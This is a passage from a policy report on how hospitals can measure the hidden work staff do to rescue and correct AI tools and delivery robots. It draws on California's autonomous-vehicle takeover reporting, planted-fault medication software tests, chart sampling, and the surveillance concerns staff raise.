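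Since 2018 the FDA has let certain manufacturers report malfunctions in quarterly summaries, which reduces paperwork without omitting events. But manufacturers can report only the malfunctions they know about, and hospitals don't have to tell them about those a nurse caught in time to prevent harm.

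## Ways to make staff compensation visible to overseers

A hospital can count the faults its staff catch without a new law, most simply by letting staff record their help as they give it. A delivery robot could have a button that a porter presses after freeing it, and a drafting tool could ask a doctor who changes a sentence whether it was wrong or just badly worded. Pressing a button takes seconds, so the porter can record the help before moving on to another job. The hospital could then report the share of tasks completed without staff help alongside the usual completion rate.

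### Counting human help: California's self-driving cars

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) collected records of this kind for more than a decade. From 2014, companies testing self-driving cars on public roads had to report each year how often the automation failed or a test driver had to take control (California DMV, *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California*, 2026).

Without these takeover reports, a regulator relying on crash records would have had little idea how often test drivers stepped in. *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)* (Khan, LeMaster and Najm, 2024) cites an earlier analysis covering September 2014 to November 2018. The cars drove about 3.7 million miles and had 124 crashes but 159,840 takeovers, nearly 1,300 for every crash, though many of the takeovers were probably harmless.

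The reports were much less useful for finding out what had gone wrong. Two companies filed about 147,000 of them and described every takeover by a human as "operator takeover". In the 2022 and 2023 reports, Khan and colleagues found distinct descriptions in only 4%. The state gave companies no list of causes to choose from, though a list might not have helped much. The nurses in Koppel and colleagues' study had one, and most of their entries recorded only that a barcode would not scan. It would be better if a robot's software recorded the place, time and software version, so that the porter only had to tap.

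The number of takeovers also depended on the drivers. Humans started 86% of them in 2022 and 2023, sometimes only as a precaution. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that takeovers may become rarer as drivers come to trust a car, even if the car has not improved. A safety blog post, *We should be worried about road testing safety metrics, not disengagements* (2020), argues that the count penalises companies whose drivers step in early and rewards those that stick to easy roads. It gives the hypothetical example of a driver who lets a car run a red light on an empty street to keep the number down. If a hospital ranked wards by how often staff rescued robots, a porter might similarly leave a robot stuck for ten minutes, hoping it would free itself.

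The DMV warned against using the reports to compare companies. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo et al., 2026) says that a fair comparison requires similar operating conditions and a count of the opportunities for failure. It recommends first identifying the decision an evaluation is meant to support, then choosing the data. A hospital deciding how many porters it needs should count the minutes staff spend helping robots. To judge whether a software update worked, it should compare the same robot on the same route before and after the update.

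#### What replaced the reports

California dropped takeover reports under rules it adopted on April 28, 2026. The DMV said in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights" because they included routine and precautionary takeovers. Companies must now report a takeover only if the test driver was responding to a failure that kept the system from driving reliably.

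Counting only the takeovers caused by a system failure removes a lot of noise, but someone has to decide that the system failed before a takeover counts. A driver who brakes because she thinks the car has not seen a cyclist may never find out whether it had. Hospitals that copied this rule would miss the faults that staff blamed on a parked bed or a tired colleague.

Another of the new reports would work for hospital robots with almost no changes. Companies must report when a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and a person has to retrieve or drive it. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), the report must state how long the car was stopped, what people tried first, whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle, and whether several of the company's cars stopped at once.

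During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times. The California DMV had previously learned of such stops only from the news and social media. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get cars moved, about once for every 50 stops. A hospital that counts stuck robots by calls to its technician may be missing a similar share.

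The new rules may not last, since a union has vowed legal action, according to Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog. The rules also seem to leave out help that consists only of advice. Self-driving car companies employ remote assistants who give a car instructions when it can't work out how to proceed, but don't drive it. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven companies the senator asked refused to say how often this happens. A hospital should log any remote help from the supplier, or a robot could appear to need less help when some of that help has only moved off-site.

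Human help can also be wrong. The senator's report cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. A tap therefore shows that someone stepped in, but not that the robot had failed or that the person was right to step in.

### Testing with planted faults

Staff can't log a fault they haven't noticed, but a hospital can plant faults to find out what they and their software miss. The best-known example in American hospitals is the Leapfrog Group's test of the software doctors use to order medicines. Leapfrog is a non-profit founded by large employers that buy health care. For the test, hospital staff set up fictitious patients with ages, illnesses, allergies and laboratory results. Someone then enters unsafe orders for these patients and records whether the software gives a suitable warning.

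Because the testers know which orders are unsafe, they can calculate the share that the software catches. Incident reports cannot show this. *National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems From 2009 to 2018* (Classen et al., 2020) found that the average score rose from 54% in 2009 to 66% in 2018. Hospitals did much better on basic checks, such as allergies, than on advanced ones, such as whether a drug suited a patient's laboratory results. In 2018, the software still missed about a third of the problems. Doctors, pharmacists and nurses presumably catch many such problems in real patients, so the test also gives an idea of how much a hospital depends on its staff to catch what the software misses.

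The score does not measure whether doctors heed the warnings. Hospitals also run the test themselves, and could raise their scores by preparing for the kinds of orders they expect. So a good score is weaker evidence of safety than a bad score is of a problem.

The test that MedStar Health plans for its AI tools would follow Leapfrog's model. Raj Ratwani said at the meeting covered by Healthcare Innovation that AI scribes leave out critical information and add things that do not belong in the note. Actors could read a scripted consultation to the scribe, and a reviewer could check the draft against the script for both kinds of error. Repeating the same script after every software update would show whether the drafts had improved or worsened before any patient was involved.

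Planted faults can also help a hospital estimate how many real ones it never hears about. If staff log planted and real faults at the same rate, then

real faults ≈ real faults logged ÷ share of planted faults logged

Suppose doctors in a simulated clinic read drafts containing 40 planted errors. They notice 10 and log 6, or 15% of the total. In their real clinics that month, they log 90 errors. The hospital would estimate that there were about 600 real errors (90 ÷ 0.15). Doctors would have noticed about 150 and corrected 60 of those without logging them. The other 450 would have gone unnoticed.

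The estimate is reliable only if the planted errors are as easy to notice as real ones and doctors read as carefully in a simulation as they do at work. Planting errors in real patients' notes would make the test more realistic, but a doctor might miss one and harm the patient. Robots are safer to test in normal use. A technician can park an empty trolley in a robot's path and check whether the robot gets round it and whether the stop appears in the log.

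### Watching the work and sampling charts

Observers can find workarounds that a button or a test would miss, including when staff bypass a system or quietly don't use it. Hospitals could copy the method of the Australian ethnography *I know I shouldn't but …*, which compared nurses' work with a map of the official steps. The researchers also noted steps that nurses skipped, and asked about each departure at a convenient moment before deciding whether it was a workaround. They observed during 44 morning, 35 evening and 12 night shifts because the obstacles nurses face vary over the day. Only one nurse declined to take part.

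Asking nurses to list their workarounds would not have been enough. The researchers note that nurses are so used to solving problems alone that they may not recognise a solution as a workaround or think it worth mentioning.

Observation is expensive, however, and staff may behave differently when watched. A nurse whose own manager is observing will probably scan every wristband until the manager leaves. An observer from another department, with no say in her appraisal, would see more of her normal work.

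Hospitals can sample charts at less cost. A reviewer compares randomly chosen drafts with the signed notes, without waiting for anyone to report a problem. The differences show what doctors corrected. To find errors the doctors missed, the reviewer also needs a recording of the consultation, which requires the patient's consent and careful storage.

A small sample will reveal common mistakes. If a mistake occurs in one draft in ten, a random sample of 29 drafts has a 95% chance of including at least one. For a mistake that occurs in one draft in 100, the hospital would need a sample of 299 to have the same chance. A monthly review of 30 drafts would therefore be a sensible check on routine quality, but it would not show that a rare and dangerous mistake never happens.

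### Time, protection and action

Staff have little reason to report faults if nobody does anything about them. ECRI recommends that managers spend time on wards, hold short meetings where staff can mention obstacles, and examine each problem soon after it happens. It also says hospitals should make solving problems an explicit part of managers' and staff's jobs and set aside time for it. Staff often find problems less threatening to discuss than errors, so a manager will probably learn more by asking what people had to fix that day than what they got wrong.

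*The Effectiveness of Management-By-Walking-Around* (Tucker and Singer, 2015), a randomised trial, shows why visiting the ward is not enough. Tucker and Singer studied an 18-month programme in which senior managers observed front-line work, asked staff for ideas and worked with them on problems. They chose the hospitals at random, and 56 work areas took part. On average, the programme made performance worse. Results were better where teams started with easily solved problems, and where a senior manager was responsible for making sure problems were resolved.

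The researchers did not assign those approaches at random, so better-run areas may have been more likely to choose them. The trial also measured performance rather than how many hidden faults were discovered. Still, it is the strongest evidence here against collecting complaints without being able to act on them. A manager who asks about a stuck robot every week but never gets it repaired may do more harm than one who doesn't ask.

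Regular contact between staff and the people who run a system may also help. The nurse who corrected the heart-failure tool's classifications met weekly with the doctors in charge, according to *Invisible clinical labor driving the successful integration of AI in healthcare*. The doctors could therefore hear about a misclassification within days.

#### Protecting people who report

Staff who have bypassed a check need protection before they will report why. Since 2005, US federal law has kept most information that hospitals send to patient safety organisations confidential and out of court. But this protection covers only the report, so a prosecutor can still use the hospital's drug cabinet log against the nurse who filed it.

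Kentucky went further in 2024 by shielding health workers from criminal prosecution for errors unless they were grossly negligent or acted wilfully. The law should reassure a nurse who makes an ordinary mistake, but it might not have protected RaDonda Vaught, because a jury found her guilty of gross neglect.

Aviation has a more practical model for everyday workarounds. American pilots can report unintentional violations to a confidential scheme run by NASA, and those who do so within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. The scheme excludes crimes and accidents. A hospital could promise not to discipline a nurse for scanning stickers instead of wristbands if she promptly reports that the wristbands do not work. Unlike the aviation scheme, this promise would have to cover deliberate violations, since nurses scan stickers on purpose. The hospital should still discipline anyone who bypasses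 a working check without good reason.

### Sharing responsibility with vendors

Ratwani argues for a "shared responsibility model", in which companies that contribute to safety problems are accountable for them. He says some states' rules on AI put the burden on hospitals, as contracts for electronic records do. He expects this to discourage hospitals from adopting the technology, so vendors would also benefit from a fairer division of responsibility.

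A hospital could start by writing data access into its contract with the vendor. The vendor would give the hospital the full log, including failed attempts and remote help, keep the original AI drafts for an agreed period, and announce software updates in advance. The hospital would send its corrections to the vendor, which would have to report what it did about them. A vendor that receives corrections from 50 hospitals could notice a fault that looks like an occasional slip at each one.

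The hospital should agree to this before the system arrives because, as Lin and colleagues explain, information about failures and how often a system was used may be impossible to recover if nobody collected it from the start. They also note that the company with the best data usually has an interest in the result. They would let the company take part in the evaluation but have it disclose its definitions and methods, and have outsiders check the conclusions where possible.

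No trial shows that such contracts reduce faults. The companies refused to tell a senator how often remote assistants step in, which suggests that vendors will not volunteer this kind of information. A large hospital group can insist on getting it before signing, but a small hospital may have to accept the standard contract or buy through a group.

Paying the supplier only for unaided deliveries could create new problems. The supplier might make its robots less cautious so that they stopped less often, or argue that a porter who moved a bed had not really helped the robot. It would be safer for the hospital to pay the supplier for responding to reported faults, and to use the rate of unaided deliveries only to inform both sides.

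### Objections from staff and patients

#### Surveillance

Recording every rescue also records where a porter was and how long the job took. *AI is making hospital nursing professionals feel watched* (Diaz, 2026) reports on a September survey in which 65% of hospital nursing professionals said there was behavioural tracking. This suggests that staff would have reason to be suspicious of a new button for recording rescues, although the figure does not show how hospitals use the data or whether tracking causes staff to hide workarounds.

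The Markup's *Kaiser nurses say surveillance of them is undermining healthcare* (2026) reports complaints from nurses at Kaiser Permanente's call centres that monitoring puts speed and savings ahead of quality and safety. According to KVIA's reprint of the story, *Nurses say technology is making their jobs and patient care worse* (2026), seven current and former nurses said that managers routinely criticise those who spend more than 15 minutes on a call. Seven nurses are too few to represent the whole company, but a porter who has heard such stories may well free the robot without pressing the button, and the hospital then loses the information it wanted.

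Not all hospitals accept this account. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Why some nurses see AI as workplace ‘surveillance’*, a union nurse says algorithms use the data to make inaccurate decisions about care and staffing. The Michigan Health & Hospital Association disagrees that AI is a tool for monitoring workers and says hospitals mainly aim to improve results for patients. Even if that is true today, a future manager could use old data for another purpose.

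The best protection is to collect less data. The button need not record who pressed it, and managers could see monthly totals for each robot rather than totals for each shift, which would identify a porter working a night shift alone even without a name. A written agreement with staff should also rule out using the data in appraisals. Bargaining over AI has some precedent. Nurses at 17 HCA hospitals recently won protections, although the union nurse says hospitals do not always follow such rules.

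#### More work for the people who help

Logging adds to the invisible work it is supposed to reveal. Susan, the fictional nurse in Wells and Park's report, deals with at least eight kinds of AI in one shift, and she would not welcome eight new logging buttons. If a doctor corrects 40 errors a day in AI drafts and spends five seconds logging each, the logging takes more than three minutes a day, or nearly 28 hours a day across 500 doctors.

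If each doctor logged corrections for only one week in ten, their combined logging time would fall to less than three hours a day, and the logs would still show which mistakes were common. The hospital should count that time as work and reduce other paperwork to make room for it.

#### Banning workarounds

Managers who can see a workaround may be tempted to forbid it. If nurses carry urgent samples by hand because the robot is late, a ban would raise the robot's share of deliveries but delay patients' results. Staff may also turn to a worse workaround, which nurses in Tucker's experiment were more likely to use when the approved fix was far away. ECRI is generally wary of workarounds but accepts that some may be better than the official procedure.

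Some bypasses need to end, but the hospital should replace the unreadable wristbands before it takes away the spare barcodes. There is rarely a good reason to stop staff from compensating for a fault while it keeps happening.

### An illustration: one robot on one ward

The following design is an illustration that combines these proposals. The numbers are invented, and a real hospital would need to set its own.

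A robot makes 300 trips a month carrying samples from a ward to the laboratory. Five fail, so the dashboard shows a 98% completion rate. The robot has a help button that does not record names. In the first three months, an observer from another department follows 90 randomly chosen trips. Staff help the robot on 20 of them and press the button on 12.

Staff therefore helped on 22% of trips, or an estimated 67 a month, and the unaided completion rate is about 76%. Chance alone could put the true number of assisted trips between about 45 and 95 a month. Staff pressed the button for six in ten rescues, so in later months the hospital can get a rough estimate of rescues by dividing the number of presses by 0.6. A typical month would have 40 presses, which gives about 67 rescues.

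| What to record | Who reads it | What triggers action |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions and delayed urgent samples | The safety lead, the same day | A single event takes the robot off that route until someone has found the cause |
| Stops of two minutes or more, with the place, software version and any remote help | The hospital's robot technician, every day | After three stops at one spot in a week, the technician goes to look |
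| Taps on the help button | The technician, ward manager and a staff representative, every month | At 60 taps in a month, the supplier must investigate and reply within two weeks |
| Samples that reach the laboratory by robot and by hand | The laboratory manager, every month | If the robot's share falls by a quarter, someone asks the nurses why |
| Trips followed by an observer | The safety committee, once a year | If staff tapped for fewer than half of the rescues, the committee asks them what puts them off |

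After each software update, the technician also parks an empty trolley on the route to check that the robot can still get round it. Staff can read a notice at the robot's charging point that lists what the hospital has fixed and what it is still waiting for. People who never use the robot, such as the mail worker in Odense, need a phone number on its side.

Restricting the robot should be easier than withdrawing it. California's DMV could once act against a company only by suspending or revoking its permit, and it rarely did. The agency's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes new powers to limit a company's fleet, area, speed or operation in bad weather. The ward could likewise keep its robot away from the busiest corridor or stop using it during the morning rush while the supplier looked for the cause of the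 problem.

Following 90 trips of 15 minutes would take 22.5 hours. If each rescue takes six minutes, staff would spend about 20 hours on rescues over the same three months, slightly less than the observation would take. The hospital therefore has good reason to repeat the observation only once a year, or after a big change to the robot or the building. For a robot that carried only clean linen, the hospital might reasonably skip the observation and rely on the button.
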